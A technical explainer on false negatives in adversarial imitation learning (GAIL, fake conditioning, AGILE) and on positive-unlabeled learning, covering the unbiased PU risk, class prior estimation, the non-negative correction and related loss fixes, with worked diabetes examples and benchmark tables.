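The full set for each task had just enough demonstrations for behavioural cloning to succeed more than 99% of the time. This took 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 354,000 for PickupLoc and 250,000 for PutNextLocal. The smallest sets were 1/64 of that size, or roughly 2,000 to 5,500 demonstrations. The success rates below are averages over three runs.

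| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | GAIL with Oracle Filtering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3% | 52.3% | 99.5% |
| GoToLocal | 1/8 | 90.8% | 86.6% | 99.5% |
| GoToLocal | all | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2% | 60.4% | 98.2% |
| PickupLoc | 1/8 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 99.5% |
| PickupLoc | all | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8% | 26.9% | 66.7% |
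| PutNextLocal | 1/8 | 77.9% | 80.8% | 93.1% |
| PutNextLocal | all | 99.9% | 94.9% | 97.4% |

Filtering improved the results in every row, and by a large margin with the smallest sets. According to the paper's text, filtering solved every task with an eighth of the demonstrations, but on PutNextLocal it never reached the paper's 99% threshold for a solved task.

The benefit of filtering shrinks as demonstrations are added. On GoToLocal it falls from 47 percentage points to 13 and then to 1, although the unfiltered labels are just as wrong with the full set. This fits the calculation above, in which wrong labels do most of their harm by encouraging the discriminator to memorise the demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the labels would still be wrong, but most of the harm on these tasks would disappear.

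The experiment is good evidence because it changes so little, but filtering does more than remove contradictory labels. When 90% of rollouts succeed, only a tenth of GAIL's negatives are real failures. After filtering, all of them are, so the discriminator gets far more training in telling success from failure. Filtering also uses true success labels, which ordinary imitation learning lacks. The gains are therefore best interpreted as the benefit of knowing which rollouts succeeded.

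GAIL also had this problem on GoToRedBall, where the instruction is always the same, so the instructions themselves were not the cause. It succeeded 78.5% of the time with the smallest set and 99.7% with filtering.

In a related experiment, Żołna and colleagues mislabelled the expert's data instead. They trained plain GAIL on unfinished pieces of trajectories as well as complete ones, so the positive examples included the beginnings of demonstrations. The success rate on PutNextLocal fell from 94.9% to 85.0% with the full set. They suggest that the early part of a demonstration, before anything has been achieved, is hard to tell from a failed rollout.

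### Pairing rollouts with the wrong instruction

Oracle Filtering is only a diagnostic, because it needs a success signal, and anyone who has one could use it as the reward. For tasks with several possible goals, Żołna and colleagues propose fake conditioning, which needs no such signal. Suppose the agent is told to go to the yellow key and does so. Before the rollout is used as a negative example for the discriminator, the method replaces the instruction with a random different one, such as "go to the red ball". The rollout very probably fails at that task, in which case the label 0 is correct. Demonstrations keep their true instructions, and the policy still acts on the true instruction.

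This creates two new problems. The discriminator no longer trains on rollouts paired with their real instructions, so its rewards for those pairs may be inaccurate in ways the policy can exploit. It may also detect a fake instruction from the first observation, for instance because the room has no red ball, and so learn nothing about behaviour.

The remedy for these false negatives is a second discriminator, the Done Detector, which learns to tell complete demonstrations from the same demonstrations cut short. It doesn't train on rollouts, so its training data has no false negatives. Both of its classes come from the same recordings, so it cannot tell the label by recognising the recording. The policy's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards.

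With the smallest sets, the combination succeeded 98.9% of the time on GoToLocal, 96.5% on PickupLoc and 98.2% on PutNextLocal. Fake conditioning alone reached about 90% on each. The combination's result on PutNextLocal is surprisingly far above Oracle Filtering's 66.7%. This may be because a competent run with the wrong instruction is a more useful negative example than a clumsy failure, since the discriminator has to compare the behaviour with the instruction to reject it.

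Żołna and colleagues also reintroduced the false negatives by adding a discriminator that compared all rollouts with all demonstrations and ignored the instructions, as ordinary GAIL would. With the smallest sets, success fell from 91.4% with fake conditioning alone to 59.4% with the added discriminator on PutNextLocal, and from 90.3% to 64.2% on GoToLocal. With the full sets, the added discriminator did not reduce success. The filtering experiment showed the same pattern.

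Another variant used demonstrations with the wrong instructions as negatives and never trained the discriminator on rollouts. On PutNextLocal with the full set, it succeeded only 53.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% for plain GAIL. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the policy learned to exploit the discriminator's mistakes. Labelling rollouts as negative therefore serves a purpose. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, offers a method that labels every state the policy visits as negative because the policy might otherwise find states that fool the classifier without completing the task.

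Fake conditioning needs other goals to take instructions from. For a single-goal task, Żołna and colleagues suggest training on a wider family of tasks that includes it. An agent trained this way on GoToLocal succeeded 98.9% of the time on GoToRedBall with the smallest set of demonstrations. But this approach requires demonstrations for the other goals, and it is not clear what a wrong instruction would be for a robot that only has to walk. The results also depend on letting the agent end an episode when it considers the task done. With an eighth of the demonstrations, the agent succeeded on PutNextLocal 99.6% of the time when it had this option and 15.9% when it did not.

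### Dropping the rollouts with the highest scores

AGILE, an earlier method, tries to find the false negatives using the discriminator's own scores. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues introduced it in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), where they trained agents to move coloured blocks around a small grid according to instructions. The discriminator learns from examples of finished arrangements, and the policy receives a reward of 1 at each step where D exceeds 0.5. Before each discriminator update, AGILE ranks the rollout states by D and discards the highest-scoring ones, assuming they are probably successes. It keeps only the remaining share, ρ, for training.

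AGILE worked best with ρ at 25%, which discards three quarters of the rollout states. At that setting it succeeded 99.5% of the time. With larger values of ρ, the policy learned faster at first, but its performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. The reward threshold may be the cause. As successes accumulate among the negatives, D for a success falls towards 1/2, where a small error can change the reward from 1 to 0. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, because the best results used more than 100,000.

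The method's weakness is that the right ρ depends on how often the policy succeeds, which is unknown and changes during training. If 5% of the rollout states are successes, discarding the top 75% removes at least 70 failures out of every 100 states, including the near misses that D would learn most from. If 95% are successes, even a perfect ranking leaves 20 successes among the 25 remaining states. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ separately for each task, which requires some way of measuring success.

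The ranking can also fail, because a discriminator that has memorised the demonstrations gives successful rollouts low scores, so AGILE keeps them as negatives. AGILE also discards states that the discriminator wrongly gives high scores, so the discriminator is never trained to correct those errors. Actor early stopping, which Żołna and colleagues used in TRAIL to keep successes out of the policy's data, also relies on the discriminator's scores to decide when a rollout is going well.

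A robot that learns one task from demonstrations alone has no success signal and no other instructions to draw on, and its discriminator's scores may be unreliable. Some of its rollouts succeed, but nobody can tell which ones. The discriminator therefore needs a way to learn from the rollouts without treating them all as failures.

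## Positive-unlabeled learning and why its unbiased risk goes negative

Medical records have a similar gap in their labels. They list the diseases that doctors have found, but usually not the ones the patient doesn't have, and many people with diabetes are never diagnosed. Someone training a classifier to recognise diabetes from these records has one group of patients who certainly have it and a much larger group who may or may not. Treating everyone in the second group as healthy would train the classifier to label some diabetics as healthy, much as GAIL trains its discriminator to label some successes as failures.

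Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning deals with data of this kind. The diabetes example comes from *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of the field. The survey also describes online advertising, where a click shows interest but the lack of a click doesn't show indifference. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of wildlife sightings, since a species may live in places where nobody has reported it. In imitation learning, the demonstrations would be the labeled positives and the rollouts would be the unlabeled data.

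### Rewriting the error on negatives

Let p_p(x) be how often a positive example looks like x, and p_n(x) how often a negative one does. The labelled positives are a sample from p_p. The unlabeled examples are a separate sample from a mixture of the two,

p_u(x) = η p_p(x) + (1 − η) p_n(x),

where the class prior η is the share of positives in the unlabeled data. For now, assume that η is known.

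The classifier f outputs a probability f(x) that x is positive. Let L₁ be its loss on an example if the correct label is 1, and L₀ its loss if the correct label is 0. With cross-entropy these are −log f(x) and −log(1 − f(x)). The risk is the average loss on new data:

R = η E_p[L₁] + (1 − η) E_n[L₀],

where E_p, E_n and E_u are averages over positive, negative and unlabeled examples. The labelled positives give an estimate of the first term. The second term needs negatives, and there are none. But the mixture identity can be rearranged:

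(1 − η) p_n(x) = p_u(x) − η p_p(x).

Multiplying both sides by L₀ and summing over all x gives

(1 − η) E_n[L₀] = E_u[L₀] − η E_p[L₀].

Substituting this into the risk removes the negatives altogether:

R = η E_p[L₁] + E_u[L₀] − η E_p[L₀].

Replacing the three averages with averages over the two samples gives the unbiased PU risk. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) traces this estimator to papers from 2014 and 2015. It is still used, for example in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which repeats the derivation for a method that steers generative models away from unwanted content.

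The subtracted term corrects E_u[L₀], which is deliberately computed as if every unlabeled example were negative, so that a high score for a hidden positive counts as an error. Suppose there are 1,000 unlabeled patients and η is 0.2, so 200 of them have diabetes. A classifier flags 90% of the diabetics and 5% of the healthy patients, or 180 + 40 = 220 people. If everyone were healthy, all 220 would be errors. However, the classifier also flags 90% of the diagnosed patients, which suggests that it was right about 0.9 × 200 = 180 people in the unlabeled group. Subtracting them leaves 40 errors, which is the correct number, although we don't know which patients they are.

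"Unbiased" means that for a fixed classifier, the estimate equals the true risk on average over repeated draws of the two samples. But training varies the classifier to minimize the estimate on one particular draw, and the resulting classifier's estimate may be low because it understates the true risk.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The subtraction works only if the labelled positives are typical of all positives. This assumption is usually called "selected completely at random", because it requires every positive to have the same chance of being labelled. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls it the "most widely used and most restrictive constraint". In *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026) consider it usually unrealistic.

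Doctors are more likely to find severe cases of diabetes, for example. Suppose the classifier flags all the diagnosed patients but only 70% of the diabetics in the unlabeled group, and still flags 5% of the healthy patients. It flags 180 of the 1,000 unlabeled patients, and the formula subtracts 200. The estimated number of errors on healthy patients is therefore −20, when the true number is 40. More data from the same doctors would not correct this.

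If we know how likely each kind of positive case is to be labeled, we can correct for uneven labeling by weighting the examples. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Giving each diagnosed mild case four times the weight of a severe one restores the right proportions. Bekker and Davis note that learning requires further assumptions if we don't know these rates.

The derivation also requires the correct η. The first classifier above flagged 220 people. Assuming η is 0.1 would subtract only 90 and leave 130 apparent errors. Ninety of those are diabetics whom the classifier correctly flagged, so training would push their scores down. Assuming η is 0.3 would subtract 270 and give −50. Setting η too low therefore still treats some positives as negatives, and setting it too high rewards the classifier for giving positives extreme scores, even with unlimited data.

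Even a value of η that is correct for the population can be wrong for the unlabeled sample. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of them diabetic, and has diagnosed half of those 200. If the 100 diagnosed patients become the labeled sample and the other 900 patients the unlabeled one, only 100 of the 900 are diabetic, so the right η is about 0.11. Using 0.2 would make the subtracted term nearly twice as large as it should be. In general, if a fraction c of the positives is labeled and removed from the pool, the share of positives in the pool falls from η to (1 − c)η/(1 − cη).

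Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that most comparisons in the field had taken the labelled positives out of the unlabeled pool, even for methods that assume two separate samples. These methods got worse as the number of labelled positives grew, because fewer positives were left in the pool. Putting the labelled positives back into the unlabeled batches corrects this. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it raised the accuracy of classifiers trained with the unbiased PU risk from 80.2% to 85.9% with one choice of positive classes and from 66.2% to 77.2% with another.

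### Estimating the class prior

Usually η is unknown, and the two samples alone cannot determine it. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. A pool with 20% positives would produce the same data as a pool with 10% positives in which one in nine negatives looks exactly like a positive. Without further assumptions, the samples can only put an upper limit on η.

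Most methods therefore assume that the negatives contain no such hidden copy of the positives, a condition called irreducibility. Elkan and Noto proposed one of the simplest estimates in 2008, but it needs the stronger assumption that positives and negatives don't overlap at all. They train a classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabeled ones, then average its output over labelled positives. An average of 0.5 would mean that half of all the positives have labels. The average has to come from held-out positives, because a network that had memorised its training examples would score them close to 1, which would suggest that the unlabeled data contain almost no positives.

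Best Bin Estimation, a method from Garg and colleagues, requires only that some region of the data contain no negatives. It also starts with a classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled examples, then compares what share of each held-out group scores above a threshold. If 90% of the labeled positives and 22% of the unlabeled examples do, η can be at most 0.22/0.90, or about 0.24, because some of the unlabeled examples above the threshold may be negatives. At a higher threshold the shares might be 40% and 8%, which lowers the limit to 0.20. Once no negatives score above the threshold, the ratio equals η. Very high thresholds leave too few examples for a reliable ratio, so the method uses the threshold where the upper confidence bound on the ratio is lowest. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses this method to estimate its class prior.

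Irreducibility is hard to check. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) replaces it with the testable assumption that two features are unrelated within one of the classes, though one still has to find two such features. Suppose age and blood pressure were unrelated among healthy patients. They could still be related in the unlabeled group, because diabetics differ from healthy patients in both. One can then subtract different shares of the labelled positives from the unlabeled data, as in the derivation above, until the relation disappears. The share that achieves this is the estimate of η.

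*Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) derives the large-sample distribution of its estimate of η under random selection, which gives some idea of how uncertain the estimate is. Liu and colleagues pretrained a network on synthetic datasets with many different class priors. The network takes the positive and unlabeled samples as input and classifies the unlabeled examples directly, so the user doesn't need to supply η.

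### How the estimate falls below zero

The true error on negatives, (1 − η) E_n[L₀], is an average of losses and can't be negative. In the exact formula, η E_p[L₀] is the part of E_u[L₀] due to hidden positives, so subtracting it never removes too much. In the estimate, the subtracted loss comes from the diagnosed patients, while the loss it should cancel comes from the undiagnosed diabetics. The two cancel only if the classifier scores both groups alike.

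A classifier that has memorised the diagnosed patients scores them differently from everyone else. In the following example, η is again 0.2, the loss is cross-entropy, and both samples are large enough that chance differences are negligible unless the classifier memorises. In the last three rows, the classifier gives a score of 0.01 to everyone except the diagnosed patients it trained on.

| Classifier | Estimated error on negatives | Estimated total risk | True risk |
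| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives everyone 0.2 | 0.179 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Gives all diabetics 0.99 and all healthy patients 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Memorises, giving diagnosed patients 0.99 | −0.911 | −0.909 | 0.929 |
| Memorises, giving diagnosed patients 0.9999 | −1.832 | −1.832 | 0.929 |
| Memorises, giving diagnosed patients 0.999999 | −2.753 | −2.753 | 0.929 |

The classifier in the second row is nearly perfect, but each of the three below it has a lower training risk. Those three would miss every new diabetic, and their true risk is higher than that of giving everyone the same score.

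With cross-entropy loss, the PU risk estimate has no lower bound if the network can keep raising its scores for the labelled positives without raising them for the unlabeled examples. Let t be the network's raw output, before it becomes a probability f = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, with L₁ = log(1 + e^(−t)) and L₀ = log(1 + e^t), so L₁ − L₀ = −t. The labelled positives enter the PU risk only through η(L₁ − L₀), so they contribute −η times their average raw output. Raising that average by 1 lowers the estimate by η, however high the average already is.

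*Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the same weakness in terms of optimisation. Raising L₀ on the labelled positives lowers the total just as well as reducing L₀ on the unlabeled data, and L₀ on the labelled positives rises anyway as the network learns to recognise them.

A bounded loss limits the damage without removing the cause. The sigmoid loss, which Kiryo and colleagues use, lies between 0 and 1 and satisfies L₁ + L₀ = 1. Substituting L₀ = 1 − L₁ for the labelled positives turns the PU risk into

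2η E_p[L₁] + E_u[L₀] − η.

Apart from the constant, this is an ordinary classification loss for telling labelled from unlabeled examples, with a weight of 2η on the labelled ones. It approaches its lower bound of −η when the classifier scores every labelled example near 1 and every unlabeled example near 0. A GAIL discriminator that has memorised its demonstrations gives these scores, so it can still lower the loss by memorising after the examples are reweighted.

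Whether a model can exploit this depends on its flexibility. A linear model's raw output is a weighted sum of the inputs, such as age and fatigue. To raise the score of a diagnosed patient who is often tired, it has to give fatigue more weight, which also raises the scores of tired patients in the unlabeled group. E_u[L₀] rises as the subtracted term does, so the two roughly cancel as intended. A large network can respond to the exact combination of values in one patient's record and leave similar patients' scores almost unchanged. (A linear model can do this too if it has more inputs than there are records.)

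### The MNIST illustration

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the difference on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Even digits were the positives and odd digits the negatives, so η was about 1/2. They trained the PU classifiers on 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on 100 labeled positives and 50 labeled negatives.

With a linear model, the unbiased PU risk did well and beat the ordinary classifier. This agrees with earlier theory, which compares how quickly the two estimates settle down as the samples grow. With n_p labelled positives, n_u unlabeled examples and n_n labelled negatives, PU learning should have the advantage when

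η/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − η)/√n_n.

Here the left side is about 0.054 and the right side about 0.071. There were so many unlabeled images that they were more useful than 50 images known to be negative. Setting a floor of zero on the estimated error on negatives made no difference, so that part of the risk evidently never went below zero.

The theory requires that the model not be too flexible. The experimenters then used a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which has about 78,600 weights. On the training data, the PU risk fell faster than the ordinary classifier's risk, became negative and kept falling. On test images, the PU classifier's risk was lower at first, but it then rose and ended above the ordinary classifier's. They used the bounded sigmoid loss throughout, so the failure doesn't require an unbounded loss.

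Deep networks trained on the unbiased risk still overfitted when the number of labelled positives was increased to 1,000 in further experiments. This happened on all four datasets, which included newsgroup posts and photographs as well as digits. Garg and colleagues also say that such methods "fail badly" with models capable of overfitting. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) still lists negative risks among the practical problems of the unbiased estimate.

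Wang and colleagues report results more favourable to the unbiased risk. With the repaired batches, a deep network did about as well on CIFAR-10 with the unbiased risk (85.9%) as with the non-negative version (85.5%), probably because they saved the network at various points in training and kept the version that did best on held-out positive and unlabeled data. On MNIST, too, the unbiased risk gave good results early in training. Stopping at the right time may therefore avoid much of the harm, but it requires setting aside some of the labelled positives, which is a drawback when there are only a few.

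## The non-negative correction and its relatives

Instead of relying on early stopping, Kiryo and colleagues changed the risk itself. They replace the estimated error on negatives with zero whenever it is negative:

R_nn = η E_p[L₁] + max(0, E_u[L₀] − η E_p[L₀]).

Here the averages run over the two samples. This is the non-negative correction.

In the diabetes example, the three classifiers that memorised the diagnosed patients have a corrected risk of about 0.002 or less, so raising those patients' scores further would barely reduce it. But the nearly perfect classifier has a higher corrected risk, 0.010, so the memorisers still rank first. Whether the correction works therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as where the minimum lies.

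### The minibatch algorithm

Neural networks train on small batches, so the algorithm applies the limit to each batch separately.

1. Take a batch of labelled positives and a batch of unlabeled examples, and compute r = E_u[L₀] − η E_p[L₀] on them.
2. If r is at least −β, take an ordinary step, which lowers the whole unbiased risk η E_p[L₁] + r.
3. If r is below −β, take a reverse step, which raises r, with the learning rate multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

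The slack β allows for r being negative by chance in a small batch. With β = 0, any negative r triggers a reverse step. If β is set to its largest allowed value, η times the highest possible loss, r can never fall far enough to trigger one, and the algorithm minimises the unbiased risk. Setting γ to 0 skips any batch in which r falls below −β. Kiryo and colleagues say that γ makes little difference with optimisers such as Adam, which adapt their own step sizes.

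Applying the limit to each batch is stricter than applying it once to all the data. If r is 0.05 in one batch and −0.05 in another, the average is zero and needs no correction, but the batchwise limit replaces −0.05 with zero and raises the average to 0.025. Minimising the batchwise version therefore minimises an upper bound on the corrected risk.

### Why the reverse step matters

When the limit is breached, the algorithm uses a different gradient from that of the maximum in the formula. With cross-entropy, slightly raising an example's raw output changes L₁ at the rate f − 1 and L₀ at the rate f, where f is the example's current score. Suppose η is 0.2 and the network scores the diagnosed patients 0.99 and everyone else 0.01, so r is well below zero. The table shows in which direction and how strongly training pushes each group's raw outputs.

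| Rule when r is negative | Labelled positives | Unlabeled examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased risk | up, 0.200 | down, 0.010 |
| Plain maximum | up, 0.002 | none |
| Reverse step with γ = 1 | down, 0.198 | up, 0.010 |
| Absolute value of r | down, 0.196 | up, 0.010 |

Under a plain maximum, the clamped part is constant and has zero gradient. The remaining term, η E_p[L₁], still raises the diagnosed patients' scores a little, but nothing raises the scores of the undiagnosed diabetics, so a network that has memorised the diagnosed patients stays roughly as it is. The reverse step leaves out L₁ and moves the two groups' scores back together. To keep high scores for the labelled positives without triggering this step, the network has to give high scores to some of the unlabeled examples too.

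The limit controls how many unlabeled examples score highly, but not which ones. If a classifier gives 0.99 to the diagnosed patients and to 200 of the 1,000 unlabeled patients, and 0.01 to the rest, r is 0.008 and the total risk is 0.010, whichever 200 they are. The correction relies on the network's scores rising most for unlabeled patients who resemble the diagnosed ones. This is likely if the network has learned something about diabetes, but unlikely if it recognises the diagnosed patients by their record numbers.

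Wang and colleagues' benchmark reports separate results for nnPU, the usual name for training on the corrected risk, and nnPU-GA, where GA probably stands for gradient ascent, the reverse step. On two versions each of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, nnPU-GA was more accurate by 2.2, 2.3, 0.1 and 2.4 percentage points. After they put the labeled positives back into the unlabeled batches, the differences were 0.3, 0.3, 1.1 and −2.1. So the reverse step seems to help somewhat, but not reliably.

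### What the theorems guarantee

Kiryo and colleagues first analyse the corrected risk as an estimate for a classifier chosen in advance. Replacing negative values with zero can only raise the estimate, and the unbiased estimate is right on average, so the corrected one is too high on average. How much too high depends on how often r is negative. Let C be the highest possible loss, and suppose the true value of the part that r estimates, (1 − η) E_n[L₀], is at least α. With n_p labelled positives and n_u unlabeled examples, the probability that r is negative is at most

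Δ = exp(−2(α/C)² / (η²/n_p + 1/n_u)),

and the bias lies between 0 and CηΔ. It shrinks exponentially as both samples grow.

In the earlier MNIST example with 100 labelled positives, Δ is about 0.04% when α is 0.1, but 92% when α is 0.01. The guarantee therefore weakens as the classifier improves and its true error on negatives approaches zero.

A second result bounds the distance from the true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ − Δ, the corrected estimate is within

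C √(ln(2/δ)/2) · (2η/√n_p + 1/√n_u)

of it. With 1,000 labelled positives, 60,000 unlabeled examples, η at 0.49 and δ at 5%, that is about 0.05. With ten labelled positives it is 0.43, and more unlabeled data would hardly help. Kiryo and colleagues also show that the corrected estimate has a smaller mean squared error than the unbiased one if the loss is symmetric (L₁ + L₀ = 1, as with the sigmoid loss) and unlabeled examples vastly outnumber labelled ones.

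Training picks the classifier using the data, which calls for a further theorem. Compare the classifier that minimises the corrected risk with the best one in the model class. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true risk is higher by at most

16MηK_p + 8MK_u + 2C √(ln(1/δ)/2) · (2η/√n_p + 1/√n_u) + 2CηΔ.

M is the steepest slope of the loss. K_p and K_u are Rademacher complexities, which measure how closely models in the class can match random labels on samples of the two sizes. For linear models with bounded weights, both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the whole bound goes to zero as the samples grow.

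The bound is of little use for large networks, because K does not shrink if the network can fit random labels on the whole sample, as standard networks can. *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for deep networks with bounded weights, but it includes the product of all the layers' weight norms, so six layers with a norm of 10 each would make the bound a million times larger.

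The condition on α is also hard to meet because it now has to hold for every model in the class. A flexible class includes a network that scores everything near 0 and so makes almost no error on negatives. If raw outputs can go down to −10 and half of the unlabeled data are negative, α is about 0.00002 with the sigmoid loss. Δ is then practically 1 at any realistic sample size, and the last term of the bound alone is about 1, the maximum possible loss.

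The theorem also does not match the algorithm, because it concerns the exact minimiser of the corrected risk and reverse steps do not minimise that risk. In related work, *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (Kato and Teshima, 2020) advises practitioners to use the reverse step and anyone who wants the theoretical guarantee to omit it.

The theorems also do not show that the correction beats the unbiased risk in training, so the case for using it in deep networks is empirical. The bound for the corrected risk has coefficients of 16 and 8, while the corresponding bound for the unbiased risk has 8 and 4. Kiryo and colleagues attribute the difference to the method of proof.

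### Four benchmarks with 1,000 positives

In the MNIST illustration with 100 labelled positives, the corrected risk on the training data fell and then levelled off instead of continuing below zero. At the end of training, the network trained on this risk had a lower test risk than both the network trained on the unbiased risk and the ordinary classifier.

Kiryo and colleagues then trained deeper networks on four datasets, using 1,000 labelled positives from each. They used the whole training set, including the labelled positives, as the unlabelled data. They trained an ordinary classifier on the same 1,000 positives plus a few hundred labelled negatives.

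| Dataset | Positive class | Training examples | η | Labelled negatives for the ordinary classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | even digits | 60,000 | 0.49 | about 270 |
| epsilon | one of its two given classes | 400,000 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 20News | four groups of newsgroups | 11,314 | 0.44 | about 405 |
| CIFAR-10 | aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries | 50,000 | 0.40 | about 560 |

The experiments used the sigmoid loss, β = 0 and γ = 1, and averaged results over ten random samples. Unlike the unbiased risk, the corrected risk did not overfit on any of the four datasets. It also beat the ordinary classifier on MNIST, epsilon and CIFAR-10, and roughly matched it on 20News.

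The comparison with the unbiased risk is more informative because both methods used the same data and networks. The number of labelled negatives came from a formula that favours PU learning when unlabeled data are plentiful, so the win over the ordinary classifier is weak evidence of how the two would compare with more labelled negatives. The advantage disappeared on 20News, which had the smallest unlabeled set.

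### When the class prior is wrong

The results above assume the true value of η. Kiryo and colleagues repeated the experiments with values between 80% and 120% of it. On MNIST, larger errors in η gave worse results, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On epsilon, 100%, 110% and 120% worked about equally well, with 110% slightly ahead. The best setting was 110% on 20News and 120% on CIFAR-10.

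The diabetes example shows why underestimating η has a different effect from overestimating it. E_u[L₀] is 0.929 for the nearly perfect classifier. If we assume that η is 0.16 instead of 0.2, we subtract 0.737 and r is 0.192, so the limit acts too late, and a network could first lower r by that much through memorising. If we assume 0.24, we subtract 1.105 and r is −0.176, so the limit acts too early, and the reverse step acts on a classifier with nothing seriously wrong with it. Acting too early is sometimes useful when overfitting is the main problem. Kiryo and colleagues give much the same explanation. They note that a larger η moves the method further from the unbiased risk, and that they fixed β at 0 throughout.

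*Single-sample versus case-control sampling scheme for Positive Unlabeled data* (2023) shows both failures during training. It compares two versions of the corrected risk, one for separate samples and one for a pool from which the labelled positives have been removed. Using the wrong version is equivalent to using the wrong η. When the method assumed too few positives in the pool, the correctly computed r fell well below zero and severe overfitting began after a few epochs (passes through the data). When it assumed too many, the r it computed quickly dropped to zero and stayed close to it. Reverse steps then undid useful updates, and performance declined.

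A 20% range is fairly narrow. Even small errors in η can noticeably reduce performance, according to *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024), which calls the corrected risk the "de-facto approach".

### Absolute values, flooding and density ratios

A negative estimate can also count as an error in its own right. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, replace the maximum with an absolute value:

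η E_p[L₁] + |E_u[L₀] − η E_p[L₀]|.

For the classifier that gave 0.99 to the diagnosed patients and 0.01 to everyone else, this loss is 0.913, close to the true risk of 0.929. For the nearly perfect classifier, it is still 0.010. The better classifier therefore has the lower loss here, and ordinary gradient descent moves away from memorising without a special reverse step or a γ to choose.

Its gradient differs from that of the reverse step because it includes L₁. With cross-entropy, the difference is small when the labeled positives score 0.99 (see the earlier table). With the sigmoid loss, L₁ and L₀ add up to 1 on every labeled positive, so their gradients cancel and only the unlabeled scores change. Hammoudeh and Lowd found accuracy similar to or slightly better than with the reverse step.

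Lu and colleagues had already tested the idea in a harder setting, with no labeled examples, only two unlabeled sets with different, known shares of positives. Rewriting the risk for such data introduces a subtraction into the estimated errors on both positives and negatives, so either estimate can become negative. They argue that taking the maximum of the estimate and zero discards the information in batches that produce negative values. Their preferred correction flips the sign of negative values and scales them by an adjustable factor, where 0 gives the maximum and 1 gives the absolute value. The table shows average test accuracy for deep networks.

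| Dataset | Shares of positives in the two sets | Unbiased | Absolute value | Maximum | Adjustable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 80% and 20% | 78.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| MNIST | 60% and 40% | 53.3% | 78.5% | 88.1% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% and 20% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% and 40% | 57.3% | 71.5% | 76.8% | 78.3% |

Any of the corrections is far better than none. When the two sets are similar, though, the absolute value does clearly worse than the maximum, which doesn't fit well with the argument that the maximum wastes information. Noise may be one reason. The closer the two shares are, the larger the weights in the rewritten risk, so more batches turn negative by chance, and the absolute value penalises those at full strength. For linear models on MNIST, all the methods in the table were within about 0.2 points of each other. Lu and colleagues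 also report that weight decay and dropout, two general methods for reducing overfitting, did not solve the problem.

Flooding applies the absolute value to ordinary, fully labelled training. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replace the training loss J with

|J − b| + b,

where b is a small positive number, the flood level. Above b, training goes on as usual. Below b, the gradient changes sign and the loss rises again. With b at 0.05, for example, a batch with a loss of 0.03 produces a step that increases the loss.

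Flooding resembles the reverse step but has a different justification. Zero is the natural limit for r because an error can't be negative. A training loss of 0.03 is possible, so the flood level has to be found by trial on validation data. Flooding also doesn't prevent memorising, since a network can still classify every training example correctly with a loss of 0.05, only less confidently. Ishida and colleagues report that flooding nevertheless improved results on new data.

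Kato and Teshima's setting is closer to adversarial imitation, because they estimate a density ratio, which is also what a GAIL discriminator does implicitly. Given samples from two distributions p₁ and p₂, one standard method fits a model w of the ratio p₁/p₂ by minimising

½ E₂[w²] − E₁[w].

A flexible model can make w huge at the sampled points of p₁ and keep it small at those of p₂, which sends the loss towards minus infinity. Kato and Teshima call this "train-loss hacking". Capping the model's output doesn't prevent it, because w then reaches the cap at the sampled points of p₁.

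To apply the correction, they first had to find a part of this loss that can't truly be negative. If the true ratio never exceeds some limit, and c is smaller than 1 divided by that limit, then p₂ − c p₁ is nowhere negative. That allows them to split the loss and correct one part:

−E₁[w − (c/2)w²] + max(0, ½ E₂[w²] − (c/2) E₁[w²]).

The constant c plays the role of η. In PU learning, the unlabeled density is at least η times the positive density everywhere, so the ratio of positive to unlabeled density never exceeds 1/η. The first term also behaves better than its PU counterpart because, once the second part is clamped, the first term is lowest at w = 1/c. This gives w a finite target at the sampled points instead of letting it grow without bound.

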